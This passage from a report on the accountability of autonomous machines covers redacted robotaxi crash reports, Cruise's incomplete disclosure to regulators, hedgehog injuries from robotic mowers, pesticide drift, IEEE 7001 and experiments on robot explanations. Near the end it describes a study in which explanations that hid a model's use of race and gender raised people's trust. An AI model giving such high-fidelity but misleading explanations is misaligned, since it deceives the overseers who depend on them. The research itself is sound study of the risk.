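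Lambert's site, Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to local news. Its journalists convert the reported time to local time and compare it with the police account, then check the city, the vehicle and whether anyone died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches. In October 2025, one Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. The reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph. Tesla withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the system was within its approved conditions, the fields most likely to help explain why the cars had stopped.

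Regulators can keep their own assessments secret as well. Popa also reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised" system in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its Cybercab, and that the public version of the company's reply contained no information.

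Tesla has been more open about at least one crash of a driverless car. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 summary of a crash in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board, one of whom later reported seeking medical care. This single report shows that a company can describe a crash in a few sentences without revealing how its software works.

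None of this would apply to the sprayer, because the order covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads, and crashes on those roads. If a robot hit a farmer in a field, the order would not require a report.

### What Cruise told its regulators

A regulator with full powers can still be misled if it relies on a company's account of a record. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

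The car's data showed both the dragging and its cause. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to move out of traffic. One camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her. A human driver would have known that someone had been hit and would probably have stayed in place.

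Cruise had video of the whole event by the next morning, when it began meeting officials. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Staff planned to play the full video rather than explain what it showed. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also gave journalists an account that focused on the human driver and left out the dragging.

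The California DMV said the video it saw at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete video ten days after the meeting. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, filed under the crash-reporting order, did not mention the dragging either.

| Authority | Date | Action |
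|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years |

The three fines total about $2.1 million and were for failing to disclose information, not for the crash. General Motors reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. The suspension harmed Cruise much more than the fines did. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

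Accounts of Cruise's motives differ. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, in its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted submitting a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation. The admission deserves more weight because the firm was working for Cruise and lacked the prosecutors' powers.

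In designing access rules, how the facts came out matters more than the motive. The recorder had worked and the data were intact. Officials could demand the data, but at first they had only a video call and a written summary. If they had automatically received a copy of the full recording, neither the unreliable connection nor the employee's silence would have mattered.

The omission was also in the narrative, the part of a crash report that companies may now ask to keep from the public. Anyone who can read the narrative can compare it with witnesses' and firefighters' accounts and notice that it leaves out the 20 feet of dragging. When the narrative is confidential, only the regulator can make that comparison.

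### Reasons for keeping records closed

Companies and investigators have four main reasons for restricting access, and each protects something different.

Safety investigators worry, as they do in aviation, that people who fear a lawsuit will say less. That is a good reason to protect what the contractor's employee tells an investigator about skipping a maintenance check, but a weaker reason to withhold the sprayer's wind readings, which are the same no matter who may later see them.

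A more serious objection to wider access is that a manufacturer that expects its logs to appear in court may choose to record less. The ethical black box draft would let a cautious manufacturer leave out most of the useful fields. Wider access therefore needs to come with a mandatory list of what to record, as it does for pesticide records. Otherwise, investigators might end up with less information than they have now.

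Companies most often cite trade secrets when they refuse to release a record. A network's weights may have cost millions to produce, and a competitor could learn something from thousands of camera frames paired with the network's scores. But the neighbour needs the time, the machine's position, the wind speed and the state of the nozzles over perhaps ten minutes, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from those. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota compete with Tesla and still publish their narratives, which also weakens a broad claim of secrecy. If a record does contain a trade secret, a court can examine it privately, as the ruling in the Austrian credit case allows.

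The privacy of people who appear in the data is harder to dismiss. A delivery robot films everyone it passes, and even a field sprayer may photograph a walker or somebody's garden. Electrek's journalists needed only a city, a vehicle, a time and the fact of a death to connect an anonymous report to a named victim. That identification served the public, but an insurer or a stalker could use the same method. Blurring faces would help with images, but times and places could still identify people.

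Partial disclosure using a Merkle tree solves much of this problem, because the neighbour does not need to know who else hired the sprayer that month.

Workers have the most to lose from unrestricted access. A robot's log can also show when the person beside it took a break, how fast they worked and how often they overrode the machine. The exoskeleton in the staged accident recorded electrical activity in its wearer's arms. An employer could use such data to discipline staff, and workers who expect this may avoid pressing the stop button. The word "exclusively" in the machinery regulation might help. Read strictly, it would prevent an employer from using the mandatory decision data to judge its staff, just as it prevents the neighbour from using them to prove her claim. The employer could still collect similar data for its own purposes.

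These reasons apply to different parts of a record, so they do not justify closing all of it. Access could vary with the type of data:

| Data | Main concern | Possible rule in the sprayer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Time, position, wind and nozzle settings | Other customers' privacy | Give the neighbour the minutes near her boundary |
| Camera frames | People in the images | Blur faces, and keep the originals for the court |
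| Weights and internal activity | Trade secrets | Let a court-appointed expert examine them |
| Manual overrides and employees' names | Surveillance of workers | Replace names with codes unless someone's conduct is in dispute |
| Statements to a safety investigator | Candour | Keep closed unless a court finds a stronger public interest |

The firm under suspicion should not be the one to apply such rules. If the contractor selected the ten minutes and blurred the images itself, the neighbour would have to trust it not to remove anything else. An inspectorate that received the full record first could make the selection for her, as authorities can already do with pesticide records. It would also notice if the contractor's own account left something out.

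## Damage to land, wildlife and income that logs miss

A complete and accurate log can omit harm because the robot has no sensor for it, because the harm appears later or somewhere else, or because it is the sum of many acts that were each permitted. For example, a robotic sprayer's full record would not show an inspectorate the condition of a neighbour's beans.

### Mowers that cannot sense a hedgehog

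Hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, and some owners run robotic mowers after dark. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models of mower at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They used 70 carcasses in four weight classes, from juveniles under 200 grams to adults of about a kilogram. They tested each model on one carcass from each class in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

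No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. The effects of contact ranged from a nudge to a partial decapitation, although some models never damaged a carcass. The last column below is an estimate of what an ordinary mower's log would hold.

| What happened to the carcass | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|
| The mower touched it, then turned away | An obstacle and a change of direction |
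| The mower drove onto it, but the blades stopped or did not break the skin | A lifted front and a blade stop |
| The blades cut it | Perhaps a lifted front, perhaps nothing |
| The mower passed over a small juvenile without visible injury | Nothing |

In the first row, a hedgehog and a garden chair would look much the same. In the third, a mower could kill an animal without recording anything unusual that night.

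Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran a second round of tests with 19 models and hedgehog carcasses of 250 to 600 grams, described in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*. One mower turned away without touching the carcass but drove onto it when the test was repeated. The researchers suspect that the first time it had detected something larger in the background, such as their camera. Newer models generally did less harm.

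The first round found that pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive made mowers safer, but the second analysis, which combined data from both years, found no clear effect of any design feature. The animal's height mattered more, and the risk of injury was highest at about 7 cm. Most of the 2023 tests took place at the headquarters of Husqvarna, a mower manufacturer that also supplied machines, so repeating them elsewhere would be valuable.

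Collision tests on dead hedgehogs show what happens once a robotic mower reaches the animal, but not how often mowers reach them or whether a live hedgehog would flee. *Facing Danger* therefore studied how live hedgehogs react to a robotic mower with its blades disarmed. They tended to flee or stand upright, most often with the snout tucked in.

Counts of injured hedgehogs could help show how much harm robotic mowers do, but in 2021 nobody had counted them rigorously. The evidence was mostly the suspicion of carers in several European countries, who believed that mowers were causing more of the cuts they treated. Garden trimmers and dogs also wound hedgehogs, and because injured hedgehogs tend to hide, some probably die without reaching a rescue centre. A log could show that a mower was on a particular lawn at a particular hour, but to use it, a carer would need to know where and when the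 animal was hurt.

### A proposed test, and the limits of machinery law

The 2023 study proposed a standard safety test with two sizes of hedgehog dummy. A mower would be tested on each dummy 60 times, in three positions. It would fail if its blades damaged a dummy even once, and could carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never drove onto one.

With 120 trials, the test would catch most of the dangerous mowers. A model that injured one hedgehog in 20 would have only a 0.2% chance of completing the trials without an injury (0.95^120). A model that injured one in 100 would have a 30% chance, so a pass would not mean that a mower was harmless.

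Rasmussen and colleagues wanted the test, once further validated, added to the European safety standard for robotic mowers. Until then, they advised owners to mow only in daylight and check the lawn first. The mower's log records the time of every run, so an inspector could use it to check whether an owner had followed a daylight rule, but not whether the mower had injured hedgehogs.

The European Union's machinery regulation does little to protect hedgehogs from robotic mowers. It requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed zone, carry detection devices, or both, depending on its risks. The devices must detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could endanger them or the machine's safe operation. Hedgehogs are not domestic animals and are unlikely to endanger the mower, so the regulation probably doesn't require the devices to detect them.

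The regulation's specific environmental requirements, in section 2.4 of Annex III, cover only machinery for applying pesticides, so they don't apply to a mower or to a digger that cuts through tree roots. For the sprayer, they require the manufacturer to assess the risk of unintended exposure, design the machine to prevent drift and test each type of machine. They don't require the sprayer to measure or record how much pesticide leaves the field on a given night.

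### Herbicide that lands next door

Even a flawless log of the night would leave out what matters most to the neighbour, which is how much of the spray landed on her beans. Suppose the log shows that the sprayer treated a strip 100 metres long and 12 metres wide beside her boundary, at 200 grams of active ingredient per hectare. The strip covers 0.12 hectares, so the nozzles released 24 grams. The wind gauge measured a wind of 6.8 metres per second towards the beans.

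If 5% of the herbicide drifted and settled evenly on the first ten metres of beans, 1.2 grams landed on 0.1 hectares. That is 12 grams per hectare, or 6% of the dose on the wheat. If 20% drifted, the beans received 24% of the wheat's dose. The log would be the same in both cases, but the beans might recover from the lower dose and not the higher one.

An expert could estimate the drift from the wind speed, provided the sprayer recorded it. In wind-tunnel tests reported in the *Journal of South China Agricultural University*, the share of droplets that a crosswind carried away from nozzles for spray drones was:

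- 0.4% at 1 metre per second
- 48.1% at 3 metres per second
- 75.1% at 6 metres per second

A log without wind readings would therefore be nearly useless for estimating drift. The tunnel figures do not transfer directly to the sprayer, whose nozzles are close to the crop. A computer simulation in the same study followed the measured trend closely but gave different figures, rising from about 14% to 61% as the wind strengthened. The contractor's expert and the neighbour's could choose different models and get different answers from the same log.

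Damage also takes time to show. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that herbicide sprayed by one drone team had visible effects within 10 to 14 days. By then, many of the recorders described earlier would have overwritten their images.

### What courts and investigators have relied on

Drones have made such disputes more common in China. The magazine Banyuetan (2026) found that drift from drone spraying frequently cut the yields of surrounding crops and left excessive pesticide residues on produce. *Farm Drones Cut Costs, Create Disputes, Threaten Secrecy* (2026), a blog post that summarises Chinese news reports, describes a case in Jiangsu province where a farmer's fox nuts, a kind of water lily with edible seeds, died after a company sprayed nearby fields. The farmer spent 20,000 yuan to establish that pesticide drift was the cause. After a year of litigation, he won 100,000 yuan,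 about half his estimated loss.

In the other case, drift killed a farmer's mulberry trees, and she lost the silkworms that depended on them. The robot's log would have recorded neither the trees nor the silkworms. A judge said that farmers often notice dead crops or crayfish only after the spraying, when they have no concrete proof to bring to court.

A Tianjin court that studied such cases found that resolving them required examining the drone's flight path, the distance between plots, the pesticide, the damage and the parties' statements. A drone can record its flight path, but people have to supply most of the other evidence.

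Officials in Australia investigated a drone-spraying company because of yellow grass along a boundary fence. Grain Central's *Vic court fines operator $15,000 for drone spray drift* (2026) reports that about four hectares were damaged, at a cost of around A$26,000. The incident report listed wind speed, release height, droplet size and manual flight among the causes, all of which a good log could have recorded. The magistrate stressed that operators must monitor wind closely and allow for complex terrain. The fine did not itself cover the cost of the damage.

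Outside evidence can make up for a poor record. In an earlier Australian case, the contractor's spray records lacked details such as the product's full trade name, but a laboratory found glyphosate, a common herbicide, in samples officials had taken from the damaged crop (Grain Central's *Unlicenced contractor pays cost of spraydrift*, 2016).

An Irish case that did not involve a robot shows why samples must be taken quickly. A potato grower sprayed herbicide on a windy day in September 2011 and damaged a neighbour's apples. The defence relied on laboratory results from the fruit. More than 12 years later, the judge held that these did not rule out drift, because the laboratory tested the samples some time after the spraying and the herbicide breaks down at a variable rate, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Potato farmer to pay €88,000 for spray drift damage to Dublin orchard*. He relied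 instead on the wind that day, the product's warnings and expert evidence of good practice, which The Irish Times' *Potato farm liable for €88,000 damage to orchard caused by herbicide drift* (2024) also describes.

Courts can also disagree about the same damage. In Taiwan, a farmer claimed NT$185,000 after an unlicensed drone contractor sprayed the field next to his water spinach. He lost at first, then won NT$109,400 on appeal, according to the broadcaster SETN (2026).

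Minnesota's official procedure for investigating bee deaths starts with the hive. Under the Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Investigation of Alleged Pesticide Bee Kills and Compensation Process* (2026), a state entomologist checks the hive for mites, parasites and viruses when conditions allow, and laboratories test dead bees for pesticides that the beekeeper did not apply. If the tests find no agricultural pesticide, the beekeeper gets no compensation.

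The Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Bee Kill Investigation* also sets a threshold for the number of dead bees, which is about 100 in or around the hive for every frame of live bees, with a minimum of 300 and a maximum of 1,000. A hive with five frames of live bees would need about 500. The threshold helps separate poisoning from ordinary deaths, but it excludes bees that die while foraging far from the hive.

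### Estimating what the neighbour lost

To show how much the drift cost her, the neighbour needs a *baseline*, an estimate of what her bean field would have yielded without the spraying. Proof that drift reached the beans is not enough, because they may already have been damaged. The court considered that question in an Australian case over damaged spring onions, according to Mondaq's *Spray drift could prove costly for farmers*.

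The weather may have hurt everyone's beans this year, so a smaller harvest than last year's may not be due to the spray. Comparing her harvest with one from a control field helps to remove the effect of weather. The control field should be similar to hers and too far away for the spray to have reached it.

| Yield in tonnes per hectare | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's field | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
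| Control field | 6.1 | 5.8 | −0.3 |

The control field fell by 0.3 tonnes without any drift, so she subtracts that from her own fall:

estimated loss = (6.0 − 4.5) − (6.1 − 5.8) = 1.2 tonnes per hectare

Her baseline is therefore 5.7 tonnes, not last year's 6.0. Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that, without the spray, her yield would have changed by the same amount as the control field's.

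If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low. If a disease struck only her field and reduced her yield by 0.5 tonnes, the estimate would wrongly include those 0.5 tonnes in the loss caused by the sprayer. If some herbicide also reached the control field and reduced its yield by 0.2 tonnes, the control yield would otherwise have fallen by only 0.1 tonnes, and her true loss would be 1.4 tonnes.

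She could use earlier harvests as a partial check. A difference of 1.2 tonnes would stand out if the yearly changes in the two fields had usually differed by about 0.2 tonnes, but it would be weak evidence if they had often differed by a full tonne. Several control fields would be better than one. She could also compare strips within her own field, since drift should do the most damage near the boundary, and many diseases would not follow that pattern.

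The estimate may cost more than it is worth. At an assumed price of €250 a tonne, 1.2 tonnes per hectare over two hectares comes to €600, which would not pay for much expert time.

In October 2026, a judge in north-east China handled a dispute over pesticide that had drifted from one farmer's field onto another's rice. He thought a forensic appraisal would take too long and cost too much, so he inspected the damaged area with agricultural technicians and estimated the loss from the district's usual yield and the current price (People's Court Daily, 2026). The farmers settled the same day.

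That was a sensible choice for a small loss, but a district average can understate a good farmer's loss. If the local average for beans were 5.5 tonnes, the judge's method would put the neighbour's loss at 1.0 tonne per hectare instead of 1.2.

### When every machine keeps within its limit

Suppose that 15 sprayers, run by different contractors, work along one stream on the same day. Each is allowed to let up to 2 grams of herbicide reach the water, and 1.8 grams from each does. The stream carries 200 million litres a day, and its wildlife suffers when the herbicide concentration exceeds 0.1 micrograms per litre, or 20 grams a day.

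| Sprayers at work | Herbicide in the stream | Concentration | Is each sprayer within its limit? | Is the stream? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 g | 0.009 µg/l | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 19.8 g | 0.099 µg/l | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 21.6 g | 0.108 µg/l | Yes | No |
| 15 | 27.0 g | 0.135 µg/l | Yes | No |

All 15 logs would show compliance, and all could be accurate. The but-for test fails again, because removing any one sprayer would leave 25.2 grams in the stream, which is still too much. Audita's formula would give every sprayer a grade of one quarter, since four would have had to stay away to prevent the harm. Under Audita, none would count as culpable, because none broke a registered duty.

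Small risks to wildlife add up in a similar way. If each encounter with a mower had a 1% chance of injuring a hedgehog, an animal that met mowers 50 times a year would have about a 40% chance of injury (1 − 0.99^50), yet no individual mower's record would look alarming. Traffic and habitat loss are among the many other suspected causes of hedgehog decline in western Europe, so even a careful population count could not easily isolate the mowers' share.

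Such totals matter because drone spraying is so widespread. China had 309,000 crop-spraying drones in 2025, and in a year they treated an area equal to about 1.6 times the country's farmland, according to *田间的无人机飞手，日入8000元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. At this scale, a limit that seemed harmless with a few hundred drones in use may cause harm.

### Lost work and income

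The same drones have replaced people who sprayed by hand. Thousands of farmers each decided separately to hire a drone, so the resulting harm to those workers has no time or place that a log could record.

At a demonstration in Hubei province, an old farmer calculated that treating a field of 70 mu (about 4.7 hectares) by hand took five workers seven days at 100 yuan a day each, or 3,500 yuan plus meals and cigarettes. At the recent drone price of 17 to 18 yuan per mu, treating the same field would cost about 1,200 yuan, but the five workers may lose a week's wages.

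How much the workers lose depends on what would have happened without the drone, which the drone's log can't show. According to Sixth Tone, one farmer told a man promoting spray drones that farmers had to try them because "we simply can't find anyone to do the work manually." The workers would lose nothing if nobody would have taken the job, and 1,400 yuan if only two people were available.

Drones also create work, though often for different people. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that Binchuan, a fruit-growing county in Yunnan province, had bought more than 1,260 farm drones since 2021 and trained over 1,400 qualified pilots. One young man who returned to the county now leads a team of seven, but a hand sprayer in her sixties may not be able to retrain as a pilot.

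The pilots' own income is also insecure. According to the article on the business site, the price of spraying fell about 40%, from 30 yuan per mu to 17 or 18, as more pilots entered the trade. Competitors' logs might not explain why a pilot lost customers, because every flight they record could be lawful and competent.

An economist could estimate the effect on wages by comparing counties that adopted drones quickly with counties that adopted them slowly, using the same calculation as for the beans. The assumption would be harder to defend here, because farmers may buy drones fastest where workers are already leaving. The estimate would then include losses that would have happened without drones.

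Whether lost work is a wrong is also debatable. Farmers generally have no duty to keep hiring hand sprayers, and cheaper spraying benefits them and perhaps the people who buy their food. But the workers still lose income even if nobody broke the law, and better logs would not help them. They need help from the people who set farm and employment policy.

### Gathering evidence outside the robot

Warning people before a robot arrives is probably the cheapest way to fill some of these gaps. In Japan, a notice from the city of Handa asks people who spray from drones to tell nearby residents the date, purpose, type of pesticide and contact details of the person responsible. It mentions fields near schools, hospitals, beehives and organic farms. Under a plan published by the city of Yatsushiro (2026), beekeepers share the location of their hives, and the organisers of spraying share their schedules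 and any changes.

With a day's warning, the neighbour could photograph healthy beans and ask an inspector to visit. The photographs would show that the damage came after the spraying, which no log from the sprayer could show. A warning is much less useful for hedgehogs, and it does not prevent spray drift unless somebody changes the spraying plan.

An independent inspectorate could supply the measurements that the sprayer lacks by placing collecting plates along the boundary and having a laboratory measure what landed on them. If the plates caught 12 grams per hectare, that figure would not depend on a drift model. The plates have to be in place before spraying starts, and monitoring every boundary would be expensive, so the inspectorate might choose windy sites, fields beside water and operators with earlier complaints. It should choose the sites itself, because a contractor that knew where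 the plates were could take extra care only there.

Someone has to combine many records to get totals for a whole fleet. *2026年上半年小麦“一喷三防”无人机植保监管总结报告* (巩义市政府采购网, 2026), a supervision report on publicly contracted wheat spraying in the Chinese city of Gongyi, includes flight maps for individual pilots, a combined map covering 26,700 mu (1,780 hectares), and records of checks on the pesticide bottles. Such maps can show a buyer where the contractor's drones flew. An environmental authority that combined them across contractors could also see how much pesticide was going onto the land around each stream.

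Accident reports are a poor substitute. Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries listed only three pesticide accidents involving unmanned aircraft in the 2022 fiscal year, five in 2021 and three in 2020. In two of the 2022 accidents, helicopters hit overhead wires, and the third was pesticide drift. An operator can hardly miss a crash but may never learn that herbicide reached a neighbour's field, so the low number of drift reports does not show that drift is rare.

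Knowing the total helps only if somebody can act on it. An authority could lower each of the 15 sprayers' limits to 1.3 grams, which would keep the stream's total just below 20 grams, but a sixteenth sprayer would push it over again. A daily cap for the whole stream would be more reliable, with each contractor reserving part of it before starting work. The authority would have to decide who gets a share when demand exceeds the cap, and contractors would have a reason to understate their losses.

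Prior impact assessments are meant to address harm before any machine goes to work. Two examples are the hedgehog test and the manufacturer's drift assessment under the machinery regulation, which each examine one type of machine at a time. A drift assessment for a single sprayer would not show that 15 were too many for a particular stream, so someone also needs to assess the place and the expected fleet size.

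A change in the law is a good time for such an assessment. On 30 June 2026, Canada began allowing drones to apply pesticides registered for aerial use, and these products can carry restrictions on droplet size and buffer zones, according to Sprayers 101's *Canadian Spray Drone Label Search*. *Brussels gives drones a new mission* (Jochecová, 2026) reported that the European Union is considering easing its long-standing ban on spraying pesticides from drones. Before any change, regulators could estimate how many drones will fly, which waters and habitats they will affect, and what monitoring would detect a mistake. They could also measure yields, wildlife and wages, because a baseline is much harder to reconstruct once the drones are in use.

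An assessment could cover jobs as well. Binchuan's agriculture bureau subsidizes drone purchases, so at least one decision behind the loss of hand-spraying work can be traced to a specific public body. Before paying for more drones, a county could estimate how many people still earn money from spraying by hand, and reserve part of the subsidy for retraining or supporting them. The estimate might prove wrong, but the county could be asked to defend it.

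## What affected people can do with a record

Suppose the neighbour gets the sprayer's log, either by court order or because the contractor agrees to hand it over. To get a remedy, she still has to find the relevant entries, understand them, compare them with other evidence, question someone who must answer, and get a decision or a repair.

### From a file to a decision

A sprayer that logs one record a second produces 28,800 records in an eight-hour night. The neighbour needs only those from when it was near her boundary, perhaps 600 records from ten minutes. To find them, she needs the boundary's coordinates and software to measure each recorded position's distance from it. She also needs to know which clock the sprayer used. Satellite receivers usually report Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind summer time in Germany, so an entry marked 02:14 could describe 04:14 local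 time. If she missed the difference, she would compare the entry with the weather two hours before the sprayer was there.

The entries may be hard to read. A decision code means little without the manufacturer's list of codes, and even the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident wanted an expert on the machine and software to plot the values.

Comparing the log with other evidence may raise more questions than it settles. Suppose the sprayer's gauge read 2.8 metres per second at the boundary while a weather station two kilometres away read 6.5. Someone may have edited the log, but the gauge may also have been dirty, a hedge may have sheltered the field, or the station's gauge may stand much higher, where the wind is stronger. The neighbour can't tell which from the two numbers, but she can now ask specific questions:

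- When did anyone last clean and calibrate the gauge?
- Who raised the wind limit from 4 to 7 metres per second, and why?
- Did the contractor know that beans were growing across the boundary?

The contractor may not reply. Cranefield and Oren describe Lindberg's definition of accountability, under which the person receiving an account has the right to ask for a justification and the right to impose a sanction if the actor fails to give one. The neighbour has neither right, so she needs a court or an inspectorate to ask her questions for her.

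Schedler distinguishes two meanings of "accounts". Financial accounts follow fixed standards, and an auditor can check them. Narrative accounts explain or excuse what somebody did. The log resembles a financial account, and a letter from the contractor resembles a narrative one. If the contractor wrote that "the wind was within the limit", the statement could match every entry in the log and still be a poor excuse, because the contractor might have raised the limit that evening.

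Even if the contractor admits fault, somebody still has to decide what it must do. The log contains no baseline for her harvest, so it isn't enough to determine how much she should receive.

### What IEEE 7001 gives a bystander

Engineers have tried to specify what different people should be able to learn about a robot. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems (IEEE, 2021). Anyone can download it for free.

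The standard treats five groups separately and scores a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that preceded it:

| Group | What the lower levels require | What the higher levels add |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves, or an interactive version of it | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
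| Public and bystanders | A robot that identifies itself as a machine | Warnings, and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents on the system and how its maker tested it | A simulation of the system, source code and details of training data |
| Accident investigators | A recording device, then a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements | A standard log format that includes decisions, then reasons, then tools to display the data |
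| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management, then an ethical risk assessment | Processes for ethical governance, then full audit trails of all these processes |

The neighbour belongs to the second group. At level 1, she could tell that the sprayer was a robot if she was awake when it arrived. Level 2 would be more useful. In an example about a hospital vacuum cleaner, it requires visible signs of where the sensors are and public information about what data the machine stores and why. With the same information about the sprayer, she would know that a wind log existed and could ask for it.

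Neither level would show her what the sprayer did that night. The features closest to her "why" question are meant for other groups. Level 3 gives users a robot that can explain its last action, and level 4 gives investigators a log with reasons.

A system is scored independently for each group and complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one of them. A sprayer could therefore score 4 for investigators and 0 for the public and still comply. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system "complies", and want a separate score reported for every group, which would at least show the 0.

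They also want designers to justify leaving out a higher level. In the vacuum cleaner example, the log omits reasons because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. A manufacturer would struggle to give the same justification for a sprayer that uses a neural network to find field edges.

The published IEEE standard includes economic and environmental harm, so damaged beans would count. One of its stated aims is for the public to understand who is responsible for how autonomous systems work and sometimes fail. But the neighbour would not learn the contractor's name under the first two bystander levels, as the draft's examples apply them.

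There is little evidence that robot makers use the standard. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard is meant to help designers and operators assess and improve their own systems, so some assessments may never become public.

Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, had 146 people ask a robot for advice in a mock hardware store in a laboratory. In one of five versions of the encounter, the team put up explanatory signs based on the IEEE 7001 standard. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines in every version. The study recorded participants' emotions, along with signals such as pulse and skin temperature. It shows that the standard can be turned into signs for a shop, but it did not test whether customers could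 use them to dispute what the robot had done.

### Who is told "what it is going to do and why"

Under section 1.1.6 of Annex III of the European Union's machinery regulation, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, let its operators know "what it is going to do and why" in terms they can follow.

The rule covers planned actions, so the sprayer might have to announce that it is about to turn because the field ends, but it would not have to explain a week later why it failed to turn.

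The explanation is also owed only to operators, the people who set up, run, maintain or move the machine. The regulation uses a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, an area in or around the machine where a person's health or safety is at risk.

| Person | Operator? | Exposed person? |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's employee who adjusts the nozzles | Yes | Yes, if the machine could injure them |
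| The farmer who ordered the job and stayed at home | No | No |
| A walker who crosses in front of the sprayer | No | Yes |
| The neighbour, asleep indoors | No | Probably not, unless spray could reach her |
| A beekeeper whose hives are downwind | No | Only if the beekeeper is there too |

The walker gets some protection, because the same section requires the machine to respond appropriately to "people", not only operators. If an operator can't check that the danger zone is empty, and the controls don't prevent the machine from starting while someone is there, a sound or light must warn people early enough for them to leave or prevent the start. But the walker is not entitled to a reason, and the definitions don't cover the beans because they concern injury and health.

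Limiting the rule to operators makes sense because section 1.1.6 covers ergonomics, and its purpose is to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress for people working with the machine. A walker in the sprayer's path also needs a warning far more than an explanation. The neighbour needs an explanation afterwards, and a separate rule could require the firm running the machine to explain a past action to anyone the action may have harmed.

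### Trust, understanding and the ability to contest

A duty to explain would help the neighbour only if explanations help people in her position. Most experiments have measured something else, usually trust. She would trust the sprayer if she believed it had behaved properly. She would understand it if she could correctly say what would have made it stop. She could contest its actions if she could find a mistake and get someone to deal with it. A reassuring explanation could increase her trust and make her less likely to look for a mistake.

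Winikoff tested the full and contrastive explanations described earlier on people recruited online. He kept 104 of 161 responses, removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

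Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both machines. They made people more confident in their own understanding of the system in only one of the six scenarios, and more confident that it had acted correctly in two. When participants compared the two types directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest.

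Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. That is a drawback for a company selling pancake robots, but some loss of confidence could be useful to the neighbour if the sprayer had made a mistake. The study can't show whether doubt helped anyone find an error, because it collected participants' opinions and did not test their understanding.

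In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied household robots that change their plans when they can't carry out a request. In one story, someone asks a robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household has told it to keep the counter clear. The robot puts the groceries on the table instead.

In an online study with 162 people, trust and satisfaction were higher when the robot found an alternative and explained itself than when it did neither, so either one could explain the difference. A second study, in which 24 people dealt with a physical robot, looked at how the robot's response should change with the type and severity of risk. In both studies, participants judged the robot as users who wanted it to do something for them, a very different position from the neighbour's.

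An older experiment shows why high trust can be a bad result. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They deliberately made it use race and gender, which the law students in the study had said such a model should not use. In 2019, 41 of these students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

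| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation that left them out | 70% |
| An explanation that left them out and added factors the students considered relevant | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The students had also received a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

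The misleading explanations were accurate in one sense. Their *fidelity*, the share of cases in which an explanation predicts the same result as the model, was over 97%:

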